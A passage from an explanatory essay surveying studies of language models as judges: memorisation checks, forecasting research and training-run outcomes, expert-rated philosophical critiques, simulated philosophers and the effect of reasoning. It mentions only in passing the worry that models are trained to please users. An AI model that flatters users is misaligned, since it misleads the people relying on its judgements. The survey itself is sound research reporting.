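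where the top number is larger for texts that are harder to compress. If zlib finds a text difficult but the model finds it easy, the ratio is high and the model has probably seen the text before. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in any large collection of web text, showed this sign of memorisation. The BrainBench abstracts did not.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. For some models, Luo and colleagues knew which scientific articles were in the training data, and the ratios for those articles largely overlapped with the ratios for articles that weren't. The check can detect a famous speech that appears thousands of times in the training data, but apparently not an abstract that appears once. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store such articles as general patterns and not word for word. If so, the ratio can't show whether a particular abstract was in the training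 data.

The dates make it less likely that the models had already seen the abstracts. The training data ended in July 2022 for Galactica, September 2022 for Llama 2 and December 2022 for Falcon, before the journal published any of the abstracts. Mistral's date is unknown. Some of the papers may have appeared earlier as preprints, but if that had helped, the models should have done better on abstracts from January 2023 than on those from October, and they didn't.

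The best check for memorisation was to train new models from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and everything in BrainBench. A tiny model with 124 million parameters scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and one with 774 million scored 72%. Those models couldn't have memorised the answers, so a model can beat the average expert on this task just by learning from earlier papers.

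### Which research idea will work

In BrainBench, one of the two texts is always a doctored copy of the other. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) consider that an easy task and set a harder one in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Their judge reads descriptions of two different ideas for AI research, with all results removed, and predicts which will score better. For example, the ideas might be two methods of jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules), and the better method is the one that succeeds more often.

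The pairs came from conference papers that had tested both ideas on at least three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods). The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as better. Wen and colleagues used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the papers and still found errors in 2.5% of a sample in the last of four rounds of cross-checking. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

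Their system had two parts. One searched for related papers from before that date, summarised them in full and discarded the irrelevant ones. The other was a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 older pairs. The training examples showed which idea had won but not why.

The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as correct only if both verdicts were right. This makes the scores harder to read than they look:

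- A judge that always picks the first idea scores 0%.
- A judge that tosses a coin each time scores 25%, because it has to be lucky twice.
- A judge that knows nothing but sticks to its choice when the order changes scores 50%.

The fine-tuned system scored 77%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% with the same search results, and other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues describe this as random guessing. That would be right if the models' verdicts didn't depend on the order in which the two options appeared. If they often did, the models could have had some skill despite scoring about 52%, because order bias alone would have made many pairs count as wrong.

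The same training data helped the older GPT-3.5-turbo less than GPT-4.1, raising its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues conclude that the data contained no trivial shortcut, because GPT-3.5-turbo should have been able to learn one too. They suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research.

#### The comparison with experts

As a human baseline, 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 difficult pairs on language-model research, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the five was right on 48.9% of pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. The best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, gave a combined accuracy of 60.0%.

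Of the 45 pairs, the system got 29 right (64.4%), the expert majorities 22 and the best experts 27. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The system was probably better than the majorities, but its two-pair lead over the best experts is only weak evidence that it was better than them. The full test set of 1,585 pairs gives a much more precise estimate of the system's accuracy, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way.

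The experts seem to have had almost no shared insight into these pairs. On average, each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a major conference. But a majority always includes at least three of the five experts, so they would have agreed with it 69% of the time on average even if each had decided by coin toss. Beating these experts on these pairs was therefore not a demanding test, even though they knew the field well.

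#### Surface features

A fine-tuned judge might have learned that a superficial feature tends to go with success. To test for this, Wen and colleagues split the pairs by whether the feature pointed to the winner or the loser. A judge that went by length alone, for example, would be right whenever the longer description won and wrong whenever the shorter one did.

The system slightly favored longer descriptions and showed no clear preference for newer ideas. Newness was important to check because a paper that proposes a method usually reports that it beats older ones. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference.

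Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest hundreds of other features and dropped those that almost always or almost never pointed to the winner, which left 289. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. For 34 features, the lower figure was under 62%. These features typically reflected a preference for more complex or more specialised ideas. The system was still right more often than not in those cases, so no single feature on the list explains its success. A judge that combined many weak cues could still pass all of these tests, because each test covers only one cue. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out spurious features, and they call their system a black box.

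They also tried 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, half of them written by an AI system and half by researchers. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, so the outcomes were known but had never been online. The system got 21 of the 33 pairs right (63.6%). A judge that picked at random and stuck to its choices would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

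### The 2026 follow-up

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. Each comparison was decided by one benchmark rather than a majority of several, so the same idea could win on one benchmark and lose on another. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and did not search for information.

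They trained some versions on the outcomes alone, as Wen and colleagues had. They trained others to write out reasoning first, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final verdicts. The table shows results for one of the reasoning versions. All scores require a correct verdict in both orders.

| Judge | Leaderboard pairs (869) | Pairs from other fields (705) | Wen and colleagues' pairs (1,750) |
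|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on outcomes | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

The untrained model's scores of about 3% are far below the 25% that coin tosses would give. It must have switched its choice on nearly every pair when the order of the ideas changed. After training, the Qwen models gave the same verdict in both orders on more than 85% of the leaderboard pairs. So some of the improvement came from removing order bias, and the rest from picking the better idea more often.

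A trained 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 by 16 percentage points, which supports the view that examples of outcomes matter more than general ability for this task. But the leaderboard test guards against memorisation less strictly than Wen and colleagues' test. Mule and colleagues kept the test ideas out of the training set but drew the test and training ideas from the same years, so the models may have read some of the test papers, including their results, before this training.

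The pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, all come from papers dated 2024 or later. Scores on these pairs fell below 50%. If the trained models were as consistent there as on the leaderboard pairs, about 58% of their consistent verdicts were right, only modestly better than chance. It's hard to say how much of the fall is due to the new subject matter, because these pairs also included near-ties that the main test set left out, and a different model wrote the descriptions.

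The best small model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with search but without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version, however, had reached 77% on its own test set. Some of the small model's skill carried over to pairs that other people had collected in a different way, though a larger model trained directly on such pairs is probably still better.

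### Which training run will end better

Developers who train an AI model watch its loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can predict how a training run will end from its first 20%. A language model can compare two runs by saying directly which will finish with the lower loss, or it can forecast each final loss as a number, and the run with the lower forecast is picked.

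To compare these methods, they trained 72 small language models with different settings. One setting was the length of the cooldown, the last part of training, when the model's parameters change in smaller and smaller steps. The cooldown started after the first 20% of training, so the early part of the loss curve did not show its effect, and the judge had to know already what a longer cooldown does.

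On pairs that differed only in the cooldown, Claude Opus 5 was right much more often when asked directly than when its forecasts were used to order the pair. Given the curves and settings, its direct answers were right on 92.3% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for the forecast order. When it was also given a description of each run, the figures were 82.4% and 47.1%.

The first comparison covers only 13 pairs and the second only 17, because many of the numerical forecasts weren't in a usable format. Across all 33 cooldown pairs, the direct verdicts were right 77% of the time without the descriptions and 73% with them, which is good but less striking. The pairs aren't independent, since they all concern the same question about cooldowns. A judge with one correct belief, that a longer cooldown usually helps, could get most of them right.

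GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, seems to have believed the opposite. Its forecasts implied that the longer cooldown would raise the final loss by 0.09, but the longer cooldown lowered it by 0.011 on average. When asked directly, with only the curves and settings, the model was right on 24% of the cooldown pairs. Across these pairs and those that differed in a change to the training code, its direct verdicts were right 34% of the time and its forecasts 41%, so asking directly doesn't always help.

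A larger experiment suggests why forecasts can lose information. Zhao and colleagues showed models two complete curves and two sets of settings and asked which settings had produced which curve. On 340 pairs, the five best models averaged 82% to 86%, while three others were at chance. When the models instead forecast each curve from its first 20%, and those forecasts were used to match curves to settings, accuracy was only 49% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on 260 pairs, and 47% for Claude Opus 5, on 206. The comparison is uneven because the models saw the complete curves only when asked the direct question. But when the researchers swapped the settings of two runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts moved by only 14% of the actual gap between the curves, compared with 106% when it wasn't shown the early curve. The model could apparently use the settings to some extent, but when it was given the start of a curve,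 it mostly continued it.

The verdicts also became more accurate when the models had relevant information. In a second set of 72 runs, Zhao and colleagues changed the code after the 20% mark in a way that sometimes raised the final loss and sometimes lowered it. Both models were near chance on the 36 main pairs when they saw only the curves and settings. When they were also given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 right and Claude Opus 5 got 35. On another 18 pairs, the run that was behind at the 20% mark always finished ahead. Both models got all 18 wrong without the descriptions and all 18 right with them. These results are impressive, but they come from a single kind of change that had large effects.

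On real runs from public projects, the benefit was less certain. Zhao and colleagues took 24 groups of runs and measured how far the chosen run finished from the best one in its group, as a share of the group's range. Always choosing the run that was ahead left an average gap of 5.0%. Asking the model directly reduced the gap to 3.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.7% with Claude Opus 5, but neither improvement was statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts did worse than its direct verdicts. In 51 cases where the leading run went on to win, the model chose a different run 20 times when forecasting and 4 times when asked directly.

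### Plentiful data and a definite outcome

The judges that did well in these tests had plenty of relevant training data. The models tested on BrainBench had been trained on a great deal of neuroscience, and adding 1.3 billion tokens of it raised one model's score by 3 percentage points. The judges of research ideas were trained on thousands of earlier comparisons with known winners, and did worse in fields where they had no such examples. Zhao and colleagues found that models were much worse at predicting which training runs would fail, and point out that people rarely write up their failures.

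Each question also had a definite outcome, so researchers could do more than count mistakes. They could train a judge on past outcomes, learn which of its confident verdicts to believe, and discover that GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong about cooldowns. *SciPredict* shows that judges can be inaccurate even on questions with definite outcomes, though those outcomes did reveal the inaccuracy. A judge may have read plenty of philosophy relevant to the two positions about Aunt Dahlia, but no experiment will ever show which position is right, so whether success on experiments justifies any trust there is a separate question.

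## How model verdicts compare with experts on philosophical arguments

When no experiment can settle a philosophical question, the best available check on a model's verdicts is to compare them with those of people who reason carefully about such questions. This only works if those people agree with each other, and philosophers often don't. Cooper and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having experts rate arguments instead of conclusions.

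### Conceptual questions

In the sense used here, a conceptual question has no accessible true answer and no agreed method for settling it, but argument can still make progress on it. Most of philosophy fits this definition, including ethics, free will and consciousness. Mathematics doesn't, because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle a question such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Many topics mix both kinds of question. For example, whether a list of requirements for a voting rule contradicts itself is a mathematical question, while which requirements the rule should meet is a conceptual one.

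Their main thesis is that arguments about philosophical issues are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially when the evaluator can see the context. Say Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob might object that it clashes with common intuitions about particular cases, or that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible and that the objection about intuitions is more central. They can also agree that the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is only discussing finite cases.

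As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often accept that particular arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is suggestive at best, and a weaker test than the ratings, because two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and disagree about whether it succeeds.

Another thesis is that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions. A judge that rated every argument well could still fail at this if it weighed them against each other badly.

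### The rated critiques

The 2025 dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions. A position here is any statement or argument, from one line to a long essay, and a critique is a text that argues against it. The two positions about Aunt Dahlia are both critiques of the argument about Bertie and Madeline. The dataset's positions come from books, blogs, philosophy coursework and other sources, and cover topics such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

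Six people gave 1,458 ratings in total. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, and nobody else rated more than 130. Short texts took about 5 to 15 minutes each to rate. Some critiques took more than half an hour, according to the release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*.

Each critique gets seven scores from 0 to 1, including centrality (how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false) and strength (how far the critique refutes those claims). Suppose someone argues that Z has a 75% chance of being true because X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance, and either would be enough for Z. Refuting X would lower the chance of Z to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5,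 and it refutes about a sixth of the position (1/3 × 0.5).

The other scores are correctness, clarity, dead weight (how much of the text is irrelevant), single issue (whether the critique sticks to one objection) and an overall score. The overall score starts as strength times centrality, and the rater then adjusts it for things like insight and errors. An appeal to authority adds nothing to strength, so "most philosophers reject dualism" scores 0 as a critique of dualism unless it comes with an argument.

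Here are the full scores for position A, the objection that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought":

| Score | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The model correctly identified the objection and why it would matter. Its only mistake was treating the objection as true. Even someone who thinks that nobody morally ought to do anything can accept the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

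Opus 4 called the supposed trick a well-known fallacy. Hidden "oughts" are a common fault in arguments of this kind, so the model may have recognised the type of objection without checking whether it applied. Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but a fairly typical kind of mistake, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing the model rated examples beforehand made its reasoning more thorough and prevented some of these failures.

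### The weighted pairwise error

To score a judge, Cooper and colleagues compare its overall scores with the main rater's, one pair of critiques at a time. Suppose the human scores critique $i$ above critique $j$ by a gap $d = r_i - r_j$. Then the judge's loss on that pair is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the judge also scores } i \text{ higher} \\ d/2 & \text{if it scores them equally} \\ d & \text{if it scores } j \text{ higher} \end{cases}$$

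Emery Cooper scored position A at 0 and position B at 1. A judge that gives A 0.9 and B 0.8 has the order wrong and loses the full gap between Cooper's scores, which is 1. If it gives both 0.9, it loses half the gap, or 0.5. If it gives A 0.9 and B 0.95, it loses nothing, although its score for A is still 0.9 above Cooper's. For two critiques with human scores of 0.45 and 0.43, a judge that gets the order wrong loses only 0.02. This small penalty seems right, since a gap that size might be noise.

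The judge's final score, the weighted pairwise error, is the average loss over all pairs of critiques of the same position, averaged again over positions. The 2025 results use 856 pairs from 255 positions.

Random guessing scores 0.173 on this measure, which looks surprisingly good until one works out the scale. A guesser gets half the pairs wrong and therefore loses half the average gap. So the average gap must be about 0.35, and a judge that got every pair backwards would also score about 0.35. The gaps are this small because many pairs consist of two weak critiques. (The average overall score in the dataset is only a bit over 0.3.)

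GPT-5 was the best model in 2025, with an error of 0.080. Its mistakes accounted for about 23% of the total gap, compared with 50% for random guessing. It probably got more than 23% of the pairs wrong, since mistakes are more likely on close pairs, which add less to the error. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090, both too close to GPT-5 to rank confidently. GPT-4o scored 0.146, and the small GPT-4.1 nano did no better than guessing.

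The ranking broadly followed the models' general ability. Cooper and colleagues had thought it might not, because companies train models to please users, and safety training might make the models worse at questioning accepted ideas. Letting a model "think" first made little difference.

The judges were much worse at giving critiques the right score than at ranking them. Only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a baseline that gives every critique the dataset's average score. This is a reason to ask these models which of two arguments is better and put less weight on a single score such as 0.9.

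### How far the experts agree

An error of 0.080 means little without knowing how well a human expert would do. For most of their human comparisons, Cooper and colleagues use a different measure, which covers all the scores and not just the order. Writing $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between two raters on a score, the loss is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{strength} \times \text{centrality}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

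If the human finds a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count. For position A, Opus 4's loss against Emery Cooper is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Chi Nguyen, who gave it a strength of 0.1 and an overall score of 0.05, has a loss of 0.045.

Three other raters each rated at least 100 of the critiques that Emery Cooper had rated. This is how far they and GPT-5 were from Emery Cooper's first ratings:

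| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts were closer to Emery Cooper than GPT-5 was, but they still differed noticeably from Cooper. GPT-5's loss was only about 30% to 50% higher than theirs.

In a more careful test on 52 critiques, four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements in seven to eight hours of meetings. Individual raters' scores were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the final average before the discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterwards, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5.

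This comparison somewhat favors the human raters, because each rater's own final scores are part of the average. The experts' initial ratings had weighted pairwise errors between 0.007 and 0.024. GPT-5's error was 0.068, but its margin of error was 0.07, so the difference is very weak evidence that the experts did better.

People in a long meeting may also converge because they get tired of arguing. The raters were told to change a score only for reasons related to the critique itself, and there is some evidence that scores could converge without pressure from the group. Emery Cooper went back over most of the 52 before seeing anyone else's ratings, and this alone reduced the ratings' distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. A lot of the initial disagreement therefore probably came from carelessness or misreading.

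The discussions also gave some support to the thesis about arguments and conclusions. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct still came to largely agree on how strong the critique was. Through discussion, the raters reduced nearly all of their large disagreements to a difference of 0.3 or less. Most of these disagreements had arisen because raters read a text differently or had different views about how much detail a refutation needs.

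Three large disagreements remained, and one of them shows a limit of the thesis. The position is that lacking money doesn't make a person less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.70 to 0.78, and Emery Cooper gave it 0.35. The critique relies on an intuition, so a reader who doesn't share it has little else to assess. Whether readers share it probably also depends on what they already think about freedom. Cooper and colleagues found such cases much rarer than differences of interpretation, though they note that other raters might have had a different experience.

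### What the scores can't rule out

The main measure compares judges with one person, so a judge scores higher for sharing that person's quirks. The other raters reduce this problem but don't remove it, because four of the six wrote the paper together. Philosophers with different training might agree with each other just as closely but give different scores.

A judge could also score well for the wrong reasons. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and it is often obvious which is which. A judge could therefore beat random guessing by marking down anything that sounded like a chatbot. Cooper and colleagues suspect it isn't hard to get a good score this way.

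The gap between GPT-5 and the experts may be partly due to how the researchers chose the critiques. They generated many critiques, had their best model judges rate them, and added to the dataset some that the judges disagreed on or mistakenly scored highly. These critiques are harder for models than an ordinary sample.

The dataset has since grown. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called LMCA with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. The score is now the correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Correlation ignores differences of scale, so rating everything 0.2 too high doesn't lower a judge's score. Because the human ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

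In August 2026 the best models were still well below that, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to approach it about a year later. Claude Fable 5 already got 98% right on a separate set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, which have correct answers. So leading models are much closer to the ceiling on difficult abstract problems with a definite answer than on rating arguments.

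Other studies also find that models agree with people most where people agree with each other. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked people and models the same 14 questions about tendencies in legal philosophy. People agreed with one another most on five questions (76% to 81% of the time), and models agreed with people most on the same five (75% to 79%). In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On how well each answer did its task, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement between people, but on two more subjective criteria it was only 58% and 66% as high.

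Models that match human judgements about equally well can still disagree with one another. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open-weight models compare pairs of arguments for their logic, rhetoric and contribution to a dialogue. Some models agreed only weakly with Llama-70B but matched human judgements about as well as it did, so they presumably matched them on different arguments.

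### Training a judge on expert scores alone

If models have more philosophical knowledge than their verdicts reflect, a small amount of training might improve those verdicts. The August 2026 post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, by the team that built the dataset, tests this on Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. Given a position and a critique, the model immediately outputs a digit from 0 to 9. Its score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The model is trained on the experts' scores, with no reasons attached.

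The team trained the model to match a bell curve over the digits, centred on the expert's score. The model gets some credit for a digit close to the expert's and hardly any for a distant one, which also allows for the experts' own uncertainty. Training only on the model's average score would not distinguish a model that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 9 from one that splits it evenly between 4 and 5.

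The team divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways, and training reduced the weighted pairwise error on the test critiques every time. On average it closed about half the gap between the untrained model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote out its reasoning three times per critique. (The post uses smaller test sets than the 2025 paper, so its error figures can't be set beside GPT-5's 0.080.)

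Those results come from a short training run of three passes through the data. On one of the five divisions, the team also tried twelve passes. The error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used 262 critiques instead of 343. Halving the error with so few examples suggests the model already had most of the ability it needed and mainly had to learn what the experts were looking for.

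Most of the improvement was in scoring bad critiques. In one test set, the expert scored 100 critiques at 0.1 or below. Before training, the model scored 29% of the 58 model-written ones and 10% of the 42 human-written ones at 0.9 or above. After training, it scored none of them that high. The model must have learned to tell bad critiques from better ones, because the weighted pairwise error depends only on the order of the scores and wouldn't fall if the model simply became stricter with everything.

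The difference between 29% and 10% might mean that the untrained model gives higher scores to fluent, confident chatbot prose. It might also arise because the researchers chose model-written critiques that had fooled other judges. Even the human-written junk averaged 0.62, so the untrained model scored bad philosophy far too highly whoever wrote it.

The team tested the trained judge on rewritten versions of the critiques, because a judge that had only learned to rate a certain style lower should do worse when the style changes. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it had memorised particular wordings.

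Comparing scores on originals and rewrites doesn't rule out much more than that. The untrained model also gave the two nearly the same scores, even though it gave 0.9 to junk. Habits such as making a vague complaint or restating the position before attacking it survive a rewrite, and a judge could use them as shortcuts. Testing the judge only on good and bad critiques by a single writer would be more informative, because it couldn't use authorship to tell them apart.

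Translation into Mandarin changes a text's wording more thoroughly, and the results were mixed. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions of the data. In the twelve-pass run, however, the error on Mandarin fell from 0.098 before training to 0.055, almost the same as on English. This result comes from only one division, but it is fairly good evidence that what the model learned from the longer training was not tied to English phrasing.

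### Verdicts on whole positions

Experts can agree that a critique of utilitarianism is weak and still be divided about utilitarianism, so a judge asked about utilitarianism itself has no expert consensus to match. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do in this situation, using questions with two defensible answers, such as whether there are parallel universes and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. One moral dilemma asks whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would save four others from paralysis but paralyse the patient. Most of the questions that had human answers were included only if no more than 70% of people gave the same answer.

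The study tested five models in several roles. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku were the strongest of the five. When the models answered the questions themselves and could call a question debatable, they were often neutral, especially on controversial topics and unsolved scientific questions. As pairwise judges, they read a short text for each side, written by another copy of the same model. All of them took sides much more often as judges, although they could declare a tie. They tended to favour saving more lives in moral dilemmas, and took a side even on whether it is better to watch sport on television.

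The models may have preferences that they hide in conversation, or the judges may have been comparing the two texts rather than the two positions. Some evidence favours the second explanation. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the texts with bare answers like "Yes" and "No", GPT-4o gave both answers very low scores and became extremely neutral. In the transcripts, the judges focused more on the quality of a text's reasoning and presentation than on which side the text supported.

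On the other hand, each judge called ties at about the same rate whichever models had written the arguments in a debate. Radharapu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's stance is built in. But a stable tie rate shows only that some judges are more decisive than others, not that a judge keeps favouring the same side.

Where human answers were available, they also compared how the judges' verdicts and the people's answers were distributed. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for a human distribution $P$ and a judge's distribution $Q$ is

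$$\text{JSD} = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The more decisive judges were further from the people, and pairwise judges were generally more decisive than judges that scored each side separately.

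The way the questions were chosen made this almost inevitable. Suppose 60% of people say yes. A judge that always says yes has a divergence of 0.24 from their answers. A judge that always declares a tie, counted as half a vote for each side, has a divergence of only 0.007. The second judge therefore looks far more human, even though it never picks an answer. The first judge agrees with the majority and, like most individuals, gives one answer.

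So the comparison shows that a judge's verdicts don't reveal how divided people are, but it can't show that the verdicts are wrong. Radharapu and colleagues also accept that neutrality isn't always the right response to disagreement, and that people may disagree about which questions are open. One of the benchmark's questions, for instance, is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

### Simulated philosophers

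The people in that study were mostly crowd workers and internet users. Philosophers are a more relevant comparison for philosophical positions, and *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compares models with them. It covers 277 professional philosophers who had published their answers to up to 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey. Shi and Haupt gave each philosopher's education, specialisms and interests to six models and a fine-tuned version of one of them, and asked each model to answer as that philosopher.

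They coded the answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", in steps of 0.25. Among the real philosophers, the variance within a question averaged 0.062, or a typical distance of about one step from the mean. The models' average variances ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher it answered for.

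Some of this would happen even if a model had perfect information about the profession. Suppose 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view and 40% reject it. The most likely answer for each of them is "accept", so a model that always gives the most likely answer will predict that they all accept the view. Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, which favors the most likely answer, and they list the effect of temperature as a question for future work.

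Models' best guesses can also exaggerate real differences between groups. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' guesses, the difference averaged 69 points.

Stereotypes that had little basis in the data are harder to explain away. GPT-5.1 assigned the biological view of personal identity almost entirely according to whether somebody specialised in the philosophy of biology, with a correlation of 0.93. The full survey found no significant link between the two. If specialists and other philosophers hold much the same mix of views, the best guess about a philosopher's view is the same for both groups, so the model must have been relying on the shared word "biology". The sample contains fewer than five such specialists, so the comparison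 rests mainly on the full survey.

The models predicted individual philosophers' views best on questions where the profession largely agrees, such as whether other people have minds, with a typical error of 0.11. They did worst on immortality, where the error was 0.49. Answering "agnostic" for every philosopher would have given an error of at most 0.5.

Shi and Haupt also report that models got the connections between views wrong, such as the tendency of physicalists to be atheists. Across pairs of questions, the best model's correlations had a correlation of only 0.16 with those in the philosophers' answers. This evidence is weaker, because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions on average. If they had chosen which to answer independently, only about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair (277 × 0.19²), and a correlation based on ten people is mostly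 noise. The actual number of people per pair is probably higher, since some people answer many questions, but even a perfect model might not have matched these data well.

Fine-tuning on philosophers' views worked less well than fine-tuning on their ratings of critiques. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 examples that contrasted a philosopher's actual answer with the opposite one. The overall strength of the model's correlations between questions became more realistic, but the variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it now gave the same answer for every philosopher. Experts had scored the critiques similarly enough for a model to learn a common standard, but philosophers' positions don't share one.

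*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that simulated and real physicists and philosophers of science differed by only 8% to 9% in their average agreement with each of 30 statements. But averages can match even when the simulated group lacks the real group's disagreement. If half of a group accepts a view completely and half rejects it completely, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone were agnostic.

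## Whether reasoning before the verdict makes it better

Claude Opus 4 wrote a careful-looking analysis of position A about Aunt Dahlia before giving it 0.9. So written reasoning doesn't guarantee a good verdict, but a direct verdict might have been even worse. Finding out requires giving one model the same comparisons with and without reasoning and counting how often it is right in each case.

Researchers have compared verdicts with and without prior reasoning in two main ways. Some ask for a letter or score at once, then repeat the question but ask for a short explanation first. Others switch a model's "thinking" mode on and off. In that mode the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, a skill that companies train mostly on maths and coding problems. A short explanation and a long chain of reasoning can have quite different effects.

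### Maths, code and safety

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot replies in which one reply is known to be better. The judges saw every pair in both orders. This is their accuracy with thinking off and then on, by number of parameters:

| Task | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
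|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64% → 83% | 86% → 93% | 95% → 96% |
| Difficult chat | 45% → 47% | 47% → 60% | 60% → 79% |
| Safety | 48% → 48% | 72% → 72% | 84% → 88% |
| Maths and coding | 52% → 70% | 66% → 87% | 77% → 96% |

The gains in maths and coding are large for all three models. In these tasks the worse reply usually contains a mistake, and finding it can take several steps. A judge that writes its steps down can use each one in the next, instead of having to complete every step before the first token of its answer.

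Thinking also took fairly little extra computation. It raised the largest model's average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points while using 1.8 times the computation. Showing the model seven solved examples instead raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation, because the model had to read all the examples each time.

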